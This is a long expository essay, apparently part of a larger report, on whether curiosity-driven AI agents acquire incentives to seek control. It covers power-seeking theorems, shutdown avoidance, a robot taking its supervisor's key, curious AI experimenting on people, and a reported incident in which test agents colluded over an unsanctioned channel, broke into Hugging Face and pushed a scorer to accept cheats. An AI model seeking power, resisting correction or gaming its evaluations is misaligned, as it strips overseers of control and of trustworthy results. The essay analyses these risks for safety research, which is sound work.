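"Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents" concludes that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence, because it continues to engage with the real world. This is an advantage, but it also leaves the incentive to seek control in place. Suppose an agent is learning from a locked archive and its supervisor holds the key. A reinforcement learner that can fake its own inputs, including its reward, has no further use for the archive. A knowledge-seeker can't satisfy itself with a fake archive, so it still needs the key, and it has a reason to stop anyone from changing its program before it has finished reading.

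Ring and Orseau call most of their results "statements" supported by "arguments", and they give proofs only where they can. Their case for the knowledge-seeker assumes that the agent already knows its true environment, though they expect a learning agent to behave similarly. They also assume that the agent can't tamper with the calculation of its own knowledge. In a trained robot, a program calculates the curiosity reward, and Metoyer's reset action is an example of what can happen when an agent can change the quantities used in that calculation.

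### Do the power-seeking theorems apply?

The key example concerns one small world. A general theorem would be stronger evidence, and the best-known candidates come from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They define an agent's power in a state as its average ability to achieve goals from there:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[ V*(s) − R(s) ]

R(s) is the reward for being in state s, V*(s) is the best discounted total the agent can get starting from s, and the average is over a range of reward functions. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one random draw. If the agent can either stay or move to one other state and stay there, its current state has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

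The main theorems compare the number of reward functions that favour each choice. Suppose a robot at a fork can turn left to a switch that shuts it down for good, or right to a hall with three rooms, any of which it can stay in for ever. Four different rewards can be assigned to these four final states in 24 ways, and shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of them. In the other 18, a robot that maximises its average reward over an endless run turns right. Turner and colleagues prove that a similar majority exists whenever the larger set of options contains a copy of the smaller one, subject to some further conditions. They conclude that agents maximising average reward tend to avoid shutdown.

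These theorems assume a finite world that the agent can observe fully, an optimal policy, and a reward that depends only on the current state. Information gain doesn't meet the last condition. The robot at the window is in the same place for both looks, but it gains one bit from the first and none from the second.

Counting the robot's knowledge as part of the state fixes this. "At the window, knowing nothing" and "at the window, knowing the first fact" then become different states, and a finite example still has finitely many of them. But the theorems cover most ways of assigning rewards to those states, and information gain is only one way. Many others would reward the robot for remaining ignorant or for standing beside a particular shelf, so a result that holds for most of them doesn't settle what a curious robot will do. Turner and colleagues acknowledge the general point that designers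 choose reward functions deliberately, but add that it may be hard to choose one without bad incentives.

The result about shutdown is even less informative here. If the prior has finite entropy, the agent's total information gain is finite, so its average over an endless run is zero under every policy. The theorem still holds, but only because shutting down in the first minute and reading the whole archive have the same average. The robot prefers the archive when it has a deadline or discounts the future.

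*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the results beyond optimal policies and state-based rewards to any decision-making that depends on the expected utility of outcomes. An outcome could be a complete history whose utility is the number of bits the robot has learned by the end, which removes the formal mismatch. The difficulty is counting the outcomes. Information gain depends on both what the robot did and what it saw, because the same reading can mean different things after different actions. Suppose the robot can look, take the key, try to read or wait at each of its five steps. Whatever it does first, it has 4⁴ = 256 possible sequences of actions left. If every sequence counts as a separate outcome, taking the key leads to no more outcomes than waiting, so there is no longer a majority in favor of taking it.

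The theorems therefore don't prove that a curious agent will usually seek control. The incentive has to come from the particular world, as it does in the records office, where the information is locked away, the key is the fastest way to reach it, and the robot has time to use it. Such worlds need not be rare. Turner and colleagues mention Atari video games, in which staying alive helps an agent both finish the game and earn a curiosity reward.

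Part of the disagreement depends on what counts as power. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) includes information, resources and cognitive enhancement among the things that increase an agent's power to achieve its goals. By that definition, a knowledge-seeker gains power by reading the archive, even if the supervisor gave it access.

### Curiosity as pressure towards wider capability

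Some researchers expect the link between curiosity and control to be general, and regard it as useful. Csaky (2026), in *Artificial Agency Program*, proposes building agents that receive a reward for learning progress and pay for the resources they use. In a simplified form, the agent maximises the expected value of

Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ (rₜ − costsₜ)

where rₜ is the recent improvement in its predictions, and the costs cover observing, acting, computing and storing memories. Csaky argues that this kind of curiosity "creates pressure for *capability expansion*". An agent whose learning is held back by a poor camera should prefer a better camera, and one held back by a weak arm or too little memory should try to improve that instead, as long as the gain justifies the cost.

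The proposal predicts that, across a wide range of tasks, changes that improve an agent's learning will also tend to increase its useful control, and vice versa. Csaky says that better prediction without any gain in control on important tasks would weaken this claim. The proposal also predicts that an agent able to modify its own sensors, actuators and communication channels will use resources to widen them until the drawbacks outweigh the benefits. According to Csaky, an agent that ignored clearly worthwhile improvements would weaken this second prediction.

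These are hypotheses from a working draft that plans experiments but reports none. Csaky expects learning and control to diverge often, for instance where something is easy to predict but impossible to influence. Csaky wants AI to extend human abilities as part of a combined system of people and tools, not to compete with people.

The cost terms could restrain an agent only if they were large enough. In the records office, the robot gets four bits with the key and one without it, so it takes the key if the penalty for doing so is less than three bits. The penalty for the energy needed to pick up a key is unlikely to be that large. It is also the same whether the supervisor offered the key or the robot took it without permission.

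### Would a curious AI value humans?

Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed some of the first curiosity rewards, has argued that a curious AI would be fascinated by life and human civilisation, and would therefore have a reason to protect them, at least until it understood them fully. When Elon Musk launched the company xAI in 2023, he similarly argued that an AI trying to understand the universe would want to keep humanity, because a universe with people in it is more interesting than one without them.

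The knowledge-seeking agent partly supports this argument. Killing everybody is irreversible, and it would destroy any information the agent could get only from living people. An agent that avoids traps because they end its learning should also avoid destroying a source it hasn't finished studying. It has the same reason to preserve a helpful supervisor in the records office.

The writer Scott Alexander replied to Musk in the 2023 essay *Contra the xAI Alignment Plan*. Alexander pointed out that scientists' curiosity about fruit flies seldom benefits the flies. An AI might find human flourishing interesting for a while, then move on to a different experiment once it had learned enough. It might also find it more efficient to study people by dissecting some and simulating the rest than by leaving society intact. Alexander also objected that nobody knew how to reliably give an AI a chosen goal,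 including curiosity.

Alexander's first objection fits the mathematics of information gain. Suppose an agent wants to know how often people return a lost wallet, and treats each person as an independent sample from the same population. The information from watching n people grows roughly as ½ log₂ n. Once the agent has watched a million people, watching the other eight billion adds only about six and a half bits. The reward also has no term for how people fare, so the agent is indifferent between a harmless observation and a harmful experiment that yield the same number of bits in the same time, and it prefers the experiment if that yields more.

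Schmidhuber and Musk could answer that an agent could not learn everything about people from a sample, because each person has memories and plans that nobody else has, and people keep producing new ideas. An agent that cared about such details might take a very long time to run out of things to learn, which would give it a lasting reason to keep people alive. But that would not be a reason to leave them free, because the agent could learn more from people who had to answer its questions than from people who could refuse.

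## Whether curiosity and control-seeking come apart in people, animals and trained agents

An experimenter can separate curiosity from control-seeking by offering an animal information that it can't use. If the animal still chooses the information, it wants to know for some reason other than gaining control. The results of such experiments are fairly clear. The evidence is harder to interpret when people explore freely, because a single action often brings them both knowledge and control.

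### Advance news about a drink

In *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards*, Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009) trained two rhesus macaques to choose between two coloured targets on a screen by looking at one. A shape then appeared, and a few seconds later the monkey received either a big or a small drink of water, with equal chance whichever target it had chosen. The shape showed which drink was coming if the monkey had chosen one colour, but was random if it had chosen the other.

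Within days, one monkey was choosing the informative colour about 80 per cent of the time and the other almost always. The informative shape gave them one bit of information about the drink and the random shape gave none, but neither choice let them influence the drink.

The monkeys might still have used the information to prepare their mouths, for instance by tensing their cheeks to swish the water around. To rule this out, the researchers ran a second version in which a shape always revealed the drink's size before it arrived, and the monkeys chose only whether to learn the size immediately or after a delay. Both chose to learn it immediately. When the researchers swapped the meanings of the colours, both monkeys switched to the colour that was now informative.

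The researchers also recorded from 47 neurons in the midbrain that probably release dopamine, a chemical that helps the brain learn which actions to repeat. As expected, these neurons fired more when a shape signalled a big drink and less when it signalled a small one. Many of them also responded to the targets, firing more at the colour that led to information and less at the colour that didn't. The response was stronger in the monkey with the stronger preference. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka suggest that the brain learns to seek advance information through the same system by which it learns to seek food and water.

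A follow-up experiment with monkeys added a third target, which showed an informative shape half the time. *The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice* (2016) reports that the monkeys strongly preferred always getting information to getting it half the time, and getting it half the time to never getting it.

The reason for this preference is less clear. Suppose a monkey enjoys waiting in proportion to the water it expects, with the big drink counting as 1 and the small one as 0. A random shape leaves its expectation at 1/2. An informative shape raises it to 1 half the time and lowers it to 0 half the time, which also averages 1/2, so the monkey should be indifferent. But it will prefer the informative colour if good news adds more pleasure than bad news takes away. The savouring paper proposes such a mechanism, in which surprise intensifies the anticipation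 of a reward. On that account, the monkey seeks good news and gains knowledge only as a by-product.

Beierholm and Dayan (2010), in *Pavlovian-Instrumental Interaction in ‘Observing Behavior’*, offer a different explanation, a small bias connected with working memory. They suggest the bias may be Pavlovian, an automatic response to signs of reward. *The neural encoding of information prediction errors during non-instrumental information seeking* (2018) measured electrical activity at people's scalps while they received information they couldn't use. The results fitted both the savouring account and the idea that resolving uncertainty is rewarding in itself.

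None of these explanations involves control over the outcome, so the experiments are good evidence that an animal can want information that gives it no control. They are weaker evidence for any particular curiosity reward. The monkeys wanted information about one drink, in a game whose rules they already knew. An agent rewarded only for information gain about the world's laws would soon have stopped getting any reward from either colour.

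### Free exploration by adults and children

The evidence is more mixed when people choose what to explore. *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023) analysed about 4.7 million moves by 29,493 players of *Little Alchemy 2*. A player starts with earth, fire, water and air, and combines elements two at a time to make new ones. For example, fire and earth make lava, and lava and sea make primordial soup. There are 720 elements, but only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations work. The game gives no outside reward, yet the average player made 158 attempts, and 16 players made more than 10,000.

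The researchers compared two strategies. One is to try elements that the player has seldom used. An element's uncertainty value is

U = √[ log T / (t + 1) ]

where T is the number of attempts so far and t is the number that used this element. An element that the player has never tried therefore has three times the value of one tried eight times. The other strategy is to make elements that open up further possibilities. Here the researchers measured an element's empowerment by counting how many different elements it can help to make. "Human" leads to 83 others, whereas "alien" leads only to "UFO". The count is a simple relative of the usual measure in bits.

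Players were more likely to use a new element immediately if it had high empowerment. They were also more likely to keep playing after making such elements, whereas recent success by itself made them slightly more likely to stop. A mixture of empowerment and uncertainty described their choices best. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers removed the recognisable meanings from a simpler version of the game, and the effect of empowerment disappeared. People evidently needed some prior knowledge of the world to aim for useful elements.

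But an element that leads to 83 others also offers 83 things to discover. A player who cared only about seeing new things and planned a few moves ahead would also prefer "human" to "alien". The uncertainty strategy depends only on past use, so comparing it with empowerment doesn't rule out this kind of forward-looking curiosity. The game shows that people seek options, but not whether they value those options for their own sake.

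Dai and Gopnik (2025), in *Understand Intrinsic Motivation in Causal Learning Through Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, measured both motives in the same people. In the first experiment, about 40 adults spent up to ten minutes combining objects in a virtual pot to find a hidden rule, then predicted the results of twelve new combinations. Empowerment affected what they tried more than information gain did. An option one standard deviation higher in empowerment had 1.49 times the odds of being chosen, compared with 1.12 times for information gain. Only empowerment was linked to correct predictions.

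That result is weaker evidence about information gain than it seems, because the researchers approximated information gain by how often a participant had tried each combination, so they were in effect comparing empowerment with novelty. The link with accuracy was also weak, since the three measures together, including one of how evenly people explored, only marginally improved the statistical model.

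The second experiment used a direct calculation of information gain. Forty adults built objects from features such as colour and shape and tested them on a detector, which lit up 80 per cent of the time if all the relevant features were right and 20 per cent otherwise. This time both information gain and empowerment predicted which tests people chose and how well they identified the relevant features. The odds of a correct answer rose by a factor of 1.66 for each standard deviation of information gain and 2.10 for each of empowerment.

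The correlations between the measures in this experiment were close to zero, ranging from −0.02 to 0.12, so a person's exploration can be high on one measure and low on the other. People still favoured tests that were high on both, more than the separate effects would predict. The results don't establish that empowerment makes people learn better, because the researchers didn't assign anyone to explore in a particular way. Better learners may have found the effective tests sooner.

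In *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, Gopnik and colleagues argue that causal learning and control are closely connected. They start from the view that one thing causes another if intervening on the first would change the second. Learning about causes therefore means learning what interventions do, which an agent also needs to know to control things. They conclude that an accurate causal model necessarily increases an agent's empowerment, and that increasing empowerment leads to a more accurate model.

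Not every discovery gives an agent more control. A robot that discovers a switch doesn't work has a better causal model but a lower estimate of its own control. Someone who learns that the moon causes the tides, an example from the paper, still can't move the moon. An agent can also gain control without improving its model, as when a robot picks up a key it already understands. The paper notes that an agent can increase its empowerment either by learning how the world works or by changing it, as engineers do when they build a car with an accelerator pedal.

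The paper's experiment gave adults and children aged five to ten a choice of three virtual machines. One was controllable but didn't vary, one varied but wasn't controllable, and the third was both variable and controllable because its output depended systematically on its input. People of all ages overwhelmingly chose the third machine for a range of new tasks. Empowerment, which measures the user's influence over the output, predicts this preference. If four inputs give four different outputs, the user has two bits of influence, but if all four give the same output, or the output is random, the user has none. Since the participants were choosing a machine for a task, their preference shows that they recognised a useful tool, not that they wanted control for its own sake.

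### Software agents in rooms with lava and locked doors

A researcher can give each software agent exactly one reward and see what it does. *From Curiosity to Competence* did this in a small grid world with walls, slippery ice, and lava that ended the episode. The agent started in a corner and had to pass through a gap between walls and lava to reach the rest of the grid. In the first set of tests, each agent had a table of the positions it could occupy and learned what its moves did in each one. The researchers tested each reward in five runs of 10,000 steps.

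The agent rewarded for information gain discovered the most, but it also died often, because it kept returning to the ice to improve its predictions there and sometimes slipped into the lava. An ideal knowledge-seeker provably avoids inescapable traps, but the lava ended only an episode. The agent could then start again, so it lost little opportunity to learn by dying. The ideal agent also plans over its whole lifetime with exact beliefs, while this one relied on an approximation.

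The agent rewarded only for empowerment never left its starting place, and so never died. It could move forward, turn left or turn right, and the researchers measured its empowerment one step ahead. With three actions, empowerment can't exceed log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, and the agent already had this much on ordinary floor, so it couldn't earn more reward by going elsewhere. The empowerment-driven agents in the survival game Crafter did much more, but their measure covered an inventory that they could fill over time.

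An agent given the sum of the two rewards explored most of the grid and avoided uncontrollable places once it had recognised them. It discovered more places per death than an agent with either reward alone. The researchers also tried multiplying the rewards. As far as they knew, nobody had previously combined empowerment with a reward for knowledge in this way.

The researchers then repeated the test with Dreamer, an agent that learns its world model from images. With only the empowerment reward, it explored the whole starting room but couldn't get past the gap. The benefit of combining rewards was smaller than before.

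These results complicate the case for leaving control out of the reward. In this world, rewarding control kept the agent away from danger, so a designer who removed that reward would need another way to protect it. A penalty for touching lava would work in a grid, but only because the designer knows in advance that lava is dangerous. As in the experiments by Rhinehart and colleagues, though, rewarding the agent for control didn't make it seek more control.

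An earlier comparison gave empowerment a better result as an aid to exploration. Massari, Biehl and colleagues (2021), in *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments*, trained agents to reach a goal in grid worlds where they received a task reward only at the end. One agent had just the task reward. A second, "curious" agent also had a reward for observations that a neural network found hard to compress and reconstruct, which is roughly a reward for novelty. The third had a reward inspired by empowerment:

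r = L(without action) − L(with action)

Each L is the loss of a network that predicts the next observation. One network receives the agent's action as input, and the other doesn't. Suppose the robot flicks a working lamp switch up or down at random. In a simplified version where the loss is surprise, the network without the action has a loss of one bit and the other has a loss of zero, so the reward is one bit. If the switch is dead, the action doesn't help predict the next observation, so the reward is zero.

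The table gives the average number of steps before each agent first reached full reward over its most recent episodes. Each average covers ten training runs, and a run that never succeeded counts as ten million steps.

| Grid world | Task reward only | With novelty reward | With empowerment-inspired reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three rooms with closed doors | 6.7 million | 330,000 | 670,000 |
| Two rooms, a locked door and a key | 2.8 million | 1.2 million | 2.7 million |
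| Corridor with a key behind a door | 250,000 | 280,000 | 210,000 |

The curious agent was clearly fastest in the three rooms, and the empowerment-inspired agent was fastest in the corridor. In the world with two rooms, the differences were statistically significant only when the researchers excluded one unusual run. The experiment shows that an empowerment-inspired reward can help an agent reach a goal, but not whether empowerment alone makes an agent explore, because every agent also received the task reward. Massari and colleagues needed several assumptions to connect their reward to true empowerment, including that the two networks' internal codes can be treated as the same variable.

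### Separate scores for language models

Language models learn from text and then from several kinds of further training, so researchers can't infer their motives from a single curiosity formula. Instead, they measure what the models choose to do. In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) scored 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on curiosity, power-seeking and eleven other traits and abilities. Scores ran from 0 to 1, and the curiosity and power-seeking scores were each the average of two tests.

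| Trait | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | How often the model asks for clarification of 200 ambiguous requests | How often it chooses to explore something unknown at a cost to safety, in 150 multiple-choice questions |
| Power-seeking | How often it chooses a power-seeking option when it has no obvious task, in 1,000 multiple-choice questions | How readily its plans for 400 tasks include gathering resources or increasing its own power, under growing pressure |

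Curiosity scores were generally low. Power-seeking scores were intermediate and varied notably between models, while scores for sycophancy and bias in favour of AI were often 0.5 or more. Qwen3.5-27B scored no higher than 0.3 on either curiosity or power-seeking.

Huang and colleagues chart individual scores for curiosity and power-seeking but report no correlation between them, so their analysis doesn't establish whether the two rise together. Their overall risk score can't show this either, because it averages scores for five motives and multiplies the result by scores for dangerous abilities and for evading monitoring. A model with high curiosity and low power-seeking could have the same overall score as a model with low curiosity and high power-seeking.

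The study also compared versions of three Qwen models with and without extended reasoning. Reasoning raised the average across the five motives by 18 to 33 per cent. The largest effect was on bias in favour of AI. A rise in the average doesn't mean that curiosity and power-seeking both rose.

Even a reported correlation would be hard to interpret. With 13 models, it would have to be at least about 0.55 to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance, and five of the models belong to the same Qwen family, so they are not independent cases. A more basic problem is that it is unclear what the curiosity score measures. A model that asks what a user meant may be trying to do its task well. The framework also defines curiosity as exploring beyond the task or the authorised scope, so the trait includes some disregard for limits by definition. A model that sought out new information but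 always stayed within its permissions could get a low score.

### Agents that wanted to know how they were scored

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident with researchers from Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate environments communicated through an unsanctioned channel. They found a way to cheat on the test within four hours, then worked for days to get the scoring program to accept their cheats.

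According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR concluded that the agents' main motive was to understand how the scoring program worked. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

The agents broke into another company's systems to get information, but this is not evidence that they valued knowledge for its own sake, because knowing how the scorer worked could help them get a better score. The macaques, by contrast, could not use the information about their drink. A comparable test for a language model would offer it facts that could not affect its score and check whether it still made any effort to learn them.

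The incident resembles the records office, where the robot took the supervisor's key to reach locked information. An agent pursuing a high test score has a similar reason to seek access even without a curiosity reward, so removing such a reward would leave that incentive in place.

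## Learning a world model from observation alone

The robot in the records office takes the key because its actions determine what it gets to read. A designer can instead train a system only to predict recordings or a feed from fixed sensors, so that its outputs don't affect what it sees next. It can learn a great deal this way, including things that people discovered by experiment. But it can't run its own experiments, and some facts about cause and effect can't be learned from observation alone.

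### Why prediction gives no reason to change the world

Suppose a model with adjustable parameters θ trains on N recorded observations. A common measure of its error, or loss, is its average surprise:

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log₂ q(xᵢ; θ)

Here q(xᵢ; θ) is the probability the model assigns to observation i. The parameters θ affect only the model's predictions, not the recordings, so the model can lower its loss only by predicting better.

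An agent that acts has a second option. Its expected reward is

V(θ) = Σₓ p(x | θ) r(x, θ)

where x is a possible experience, r is the reward for it, and θ now also determines the agent's policy. A change in θ can increase the reward for a given experience, or it can make rewarding experiences more likely. The second effect is what gives a curious agent a reason to take the key. With fixed recordings, p doesn't depend on θ, so that effect is zero.

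A robot that knows the kitchen is empty at eight on three mornings in four still has an average surprise of 0.81 bits each morning. If it could lock everyone out, it could reduce that to zero, much as the agents trained by Rhinehart and colleagues made a bouncing box predictable by freezing it. A model trained on film of the kitchen can't reduce its surprise this way because it can't affect what happens there.

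The same holds for a live feed from fixed sensors, as long as nobody acts on the predictions in a way that changes what the sensors pick up. But this is true only of what the training rewards. Some people in recordings look for keys and avoid interruption, and a model that predicts them well has to represent that behaviour. If an engineer later uses the model's predictions to choose actions, the resulting agent may behave the same way.

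### A lamp and a fan

The drawback of this design is easiest to see with two variables, such as a lamp in the hall and a fan in the bathroom. Each is on during half of all evenings, and on nine evenings in ten they are both on or both off. The robot's two hypotheses are that the lamp controls the fan, which copies it 90 per cent of the time, and that the fan controls the lamp in the same way.

If the lamp is in control, the probability that both are on is 1/2 × 0.9, or 0.45. If the fan is in control, it is also 1/2 × 0.9. The other three combinations agree too:

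| | Fan on | Fan off |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp on | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Lamp off | 0.05 | 0.45 |

Both hypotheses assign the same probability to anything the robot might observe in an evening, which makes them observationally equivalent. Bayes' rule therefore leaves their odds unchanged, whether the robot watches for one evening or a million. A model used only for prediction does not need to identify the correct hypothesis, because it can forecast the fan from the lamp with an average surprise of 0.47 bits under either one.

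Suppose the robot now tosses a coin and sets the lamp accordingly, overriding whatever normally controls it. If the lamp controls the fan, the two match with probability 0.9. If the fan controls the lamp, the fan goes on or off as usual, so they match with probability 0.5. With even prior odds, the overall probability of a match is 1/2 × 0.9 + 1/2 × 0.5 = 0.7.

| Result | Probability | Posterior that the lamp is in control | Remaining uncertainty |
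|---|---|---|---|
| Match | 0.7 | 0.45 / 0.7 = 0.643 | 0.940 bits |
| Mismatch | 0.3 | 0.05 / 0.3 = 0.167 | 0.650 bits |

The robot started with one bit of uncertainty. After the test it can expect to have 0.7 × 0.940 + 0.3 × 0.650 = 0.853 bits left, so the expected information gain is about 0.147 bits. The gain is small because the fan would match half the time by chance. Repeating the test helps, and nine matches in ten coin tosses would raise the probability that the lamp is in control to about 98 per cent.

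The example leaves out a third possibility, that a hidden timer switches both the lamp and the fan. Setting the lamp wouldn't affect the fan whether a timer switches both or the fan controls the lamp, so the robot would also have to set the fan to tell these cases apart.

It also leaves out timing, which recordings usually show. If the lamp always comes on a second before the fan, the fan doesn't turn on the lamp. But a timer could be switching on one and then the other, so the order doesn't prove that the lamp turns on the fan.

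### What watching can and can't settle

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into three levels, which *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) labels seeing, doing and imagining. One question about seeing is how likely the fan is to be on when the lamp is on, and the answer is 0.9. One question about doing is how likely the fan is to be on if someone turns the lamp on. The answer is 0.9 or 0.5, depending on which hypothesis is true. Pearl writes in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) that purely statistical data is not enough to answer questions about doing.

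Imagining concerns what would have happened otherwise, and even experiments may not settle that. Suppose the robot has established that the lamp controls the fan, and last night both were on. Whether the fan would have been off if the lamp had been off depends on the circuit. If the circuit makes the fan match the lamp except on a random 10 per cent of evenings, when it reverses the signal, the fan would certainly have been off. If it makes the fan match the lamp on a random 80 per cent of evenings, and otherwise sets the fan on or off with equal chance regardless of the lamp, the probability that the fan would have been off is 0.8 / 0.9, or 89 per cent. Every experiment on the lamp gives the same statistics for both circuits.

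The general result is the causal hierarchy theorem, which *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability* (2025) credits to Elias Bareinboim and colleagues. It concerns structural causal models, in which each variable depends on its direct causes and random noise. The hierarchy "collapses" in a model if the probabilities at one level determine all those at the next. By the theorem, such models have measure zero, meaning that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being one of them.

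Observation can still answer some causal questions, because the theorem is about determining every fact at the next level without further assumptions about which models are possible. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) explains that researchers get around this limit by assuming that the true model belongs to a smaller set, sometimes on the basis of expert knowledge. If the robot knew that nothing else in the flat influenced both the lamp and the fan, and that the fan couldn't affect the lamp, it could learn the effect of setting the lamp just by watching. In *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025), the three levels give the same probabilities within a language model if one conditions only on its root variable, which has no causes inside the model.

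A third variable can also help. Suppose the kettle and the heater turn on independently, but a blown fuse is more likely when either is on. If there are no hidden causes, both must influence the fuse, because a chain of causes running through the fuse, or a fuse that influenced both appliances, would make the kettle and the heater correlated.

In *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (2012, from work dating to 2005), Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines give the exact number of experiments a robot would need to work out how N variables affect one another. Setting a variable at random shows what it affects but hides what affects it. To learn how two variables are related, the robot must therefore either set each in a separate experiment or set one and also observe both undisturbed.

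If the robot can set only one variable per experiment, it needs N − 1 experiments in the worst case, for more than two variables. If it can set any number at once, it needs about log₂ N + 1, and one of these may consist of watching alone. For a limit of k variables at a time, with k below N/2, the number is

(N/k − 1) + (N/2k) log₂ k

With eight appliances, this gives:

| Most appliances the robot can set at once | Experiments needed in the worst case |
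|---|---|
| 1 | 7 |
| 2 | 5 |
| 4 or more | 4 |

These results assume that there are no hidden common causes, no feedback loops and no bias in which cases the robot sees. They also assume that every causal link produces a statistical dependence, and that each experiment runs long enough to show exactly which variables are independent. An experiment therefore means a long series of tosses of the coin in the hall, not a single toss. The robot already knows from watching that the lamp and the fan are related, so one such series would show which one affects the other, if there is no timer.

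### Learning from other people's experiments

Recordings can contain interventions. If the robot watches a film of somebody tossing the coin and setting the lamp, it gains the same 0.147 bits as the person who did it, provided it knows that the coin decided the lamp's position. If it thinks there is an even chance that the film shows an ordinary evening on which nobody touched the lamp, the probability of a match when the fan is in control becomes 0.7, halfway between 0.5 and 0.9, and the information gain falls to 0.047 bits.

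Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) demonstrated in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that a passive learner can also learn how to experiment. They compare this to learning to be a scientist from a textbook of past experiments. In their argument, an agent first copies a routine that tests every variable, which is easy because the routine is a fixed sequence. The results then give it all the information it needs to work out the causes and pursue a goal, even in a system that did not appear in its training data.

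In the main experiment, an expert program worked on systems of five variables, A to E, with new causal links each time. It set each variable once, then chose the best action for maximising a given variable. The agent learned only by imitating records of the expert's actions. The researchers excluded from training every system in which D influenced E, directly or indirectly, then tested the agent on systems in which D was on the most influential path to E. The agent ran the experiments, found the unfamiliar link and earned close to the maximum reward. Its choices matched the expert's more closely than those of four simpler rules, two of which were based on correlations.

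When a cue showed which five of ten variables mattered, the agent also learned to test only those five, including in combinations it had never seen. The language model Chinchilla, trained only to predict the next word, could apply experimental strategies to new cases when its prompt contained worked examples with explanations. But Lampinen and colleagues mention an earlier study in which simple imitation performed poorly on a related causal task, and another imitation method did better only when the researchers forced it to explore.

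The agents in these tests learned from complete records of an expert's interventions, but they had to intervene when tested because observation alone was not enough. So passive training doesn't guarantee a passive system. An agent that has learned from recordings how to test a lamp can do so once it has an arm, even though it was never rewarded for gaining information.

### World models trained on video

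Since then, researchers have applied passive learning to much larger datasets, mostly video. Ordinary video shows what happened but not which commands a person or robot gave. A system that learns without acting may therefore still depend on records of somebody else's actions.

Meta's V-JEPA 2 model shows how small the part of training that uses actions can be. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) first hid parts of clips from more than a million hours of internet video and trained the model to predict an internal summary of the missing parts rather than their pixels. These predictions don't directly account for the effects of an agent's actions, so the researchers then trained a second network on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm under human remote control, with the arm's position in each frame. The change in position from one frame to the next served as the action.

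A planner tries out many sequences of actions in the model and picks the one whose predicted result is closest to a picture of the goal. The arm takes the first action, and the planner starts again. In two laboratories that were not in the training data, the arm always reached its target position. It grasped a cup in 65 per cent of trials and a box in 25 per cent, and it moved the cup to a new place in 80 per cent and the box in 65 per cent. For the moving task, the researchers also supplied two pictures of intermediate stages. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a review of world models, concludes that including actions and predicting summaries instead of pixels are the two keys to planning with models of this type.

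Its successor, *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026), relies on far more action data. It keeps the video encoder from an updated V-JEPA 2 and trains a new predictor on 6,692 hours of recorded robot activity, or 15,022 hours of video, because many robots had several cameras. The largest version grasped objects in 67 per cent of trials, lifted them in 50 per cent and moved them to a new place in 27 per cent. The last figure is not directly comparable with V-JEPA 2's, because RoboJEPA had only a picture of the final goal.

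Once a model has some action data, video alone can add to its skills. In *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026) started with a model trained on web video and added about 500 hours of robot data. They then showed it 12 minutes of video of people, or 20 minutes of video of a different robot, doing tasks the target robot had not learned. Performance on those tasks improved by more than 42 per cent relative to the earlier score.

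Minecraft allows a clearer comparison between watching and acting. DreamerV3 learned by playing the game, and every agent found a diamond within 100 million steps, according to *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023). In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained its successor, Dreamer 4, without letting it play. It learned a world model from 2,541 hours of human play, including the mouse and keyboard actions, and practised inside that model. In 1,000 games of an hour each, it obtained a diamond in 0.7 per cent and an iron pickaxe, which a player needs first, in 29 per cent.

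Hafner and colleagues also tested how much action data the world model needed. They trained versions on all the video but supplied actions for only part of it. They scored each version's image accuracy on a scale where 0 per cent matched a model trained with no actions and 100 per cent matched one trained with all of them. With 10 hours of actions, the model scored 53 per cent on one measure of accuracy and 75 per cent on another. With 100 hours, it scored 85 and 100 per cent. The scores measure how well the model predicted the images that follow an action, not how well an agent would play.

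Practising inside a world model restores part of the incentive to seek control that learning from fixed recordings removes. The policy can't affect the recordings, but its actions affect what happens in the imagined game, and training rewards it for the results. Dreamer 4 was rewarded for completing tasks. If a designer rewarded information gain instead, and the world model included locked archives, the policy could learn in imagination to take the supervisor's key.

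*Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (Ryu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Mirror, a system in which a video model generates the next frames of a successful game and a second network works out which action would produce them. When the second network learned from about 3,000 hours of human play with recorded actions, Mirror obtained diamonds in 5.5 per cent of 128 games.

The researchers also trained the second network without any record of human actions. It guessed an action, added some random variation and learned from the result which action had caused which change. After 140 hours of play, Mirror made an iron pickaxe in 15.6 per cent of games but never got a diamond. One difficulty was that some actions leave no visible trace. This version needed neither rewards nor records of anyone else's actions, but it did not learn by observation alone, because it used its own actions in place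 of the missing records.

| System | Records of others' actions | Its own practice in the real environment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | Under 62 hours | None | Moved a cup in 80% of trials, a box in 65% |
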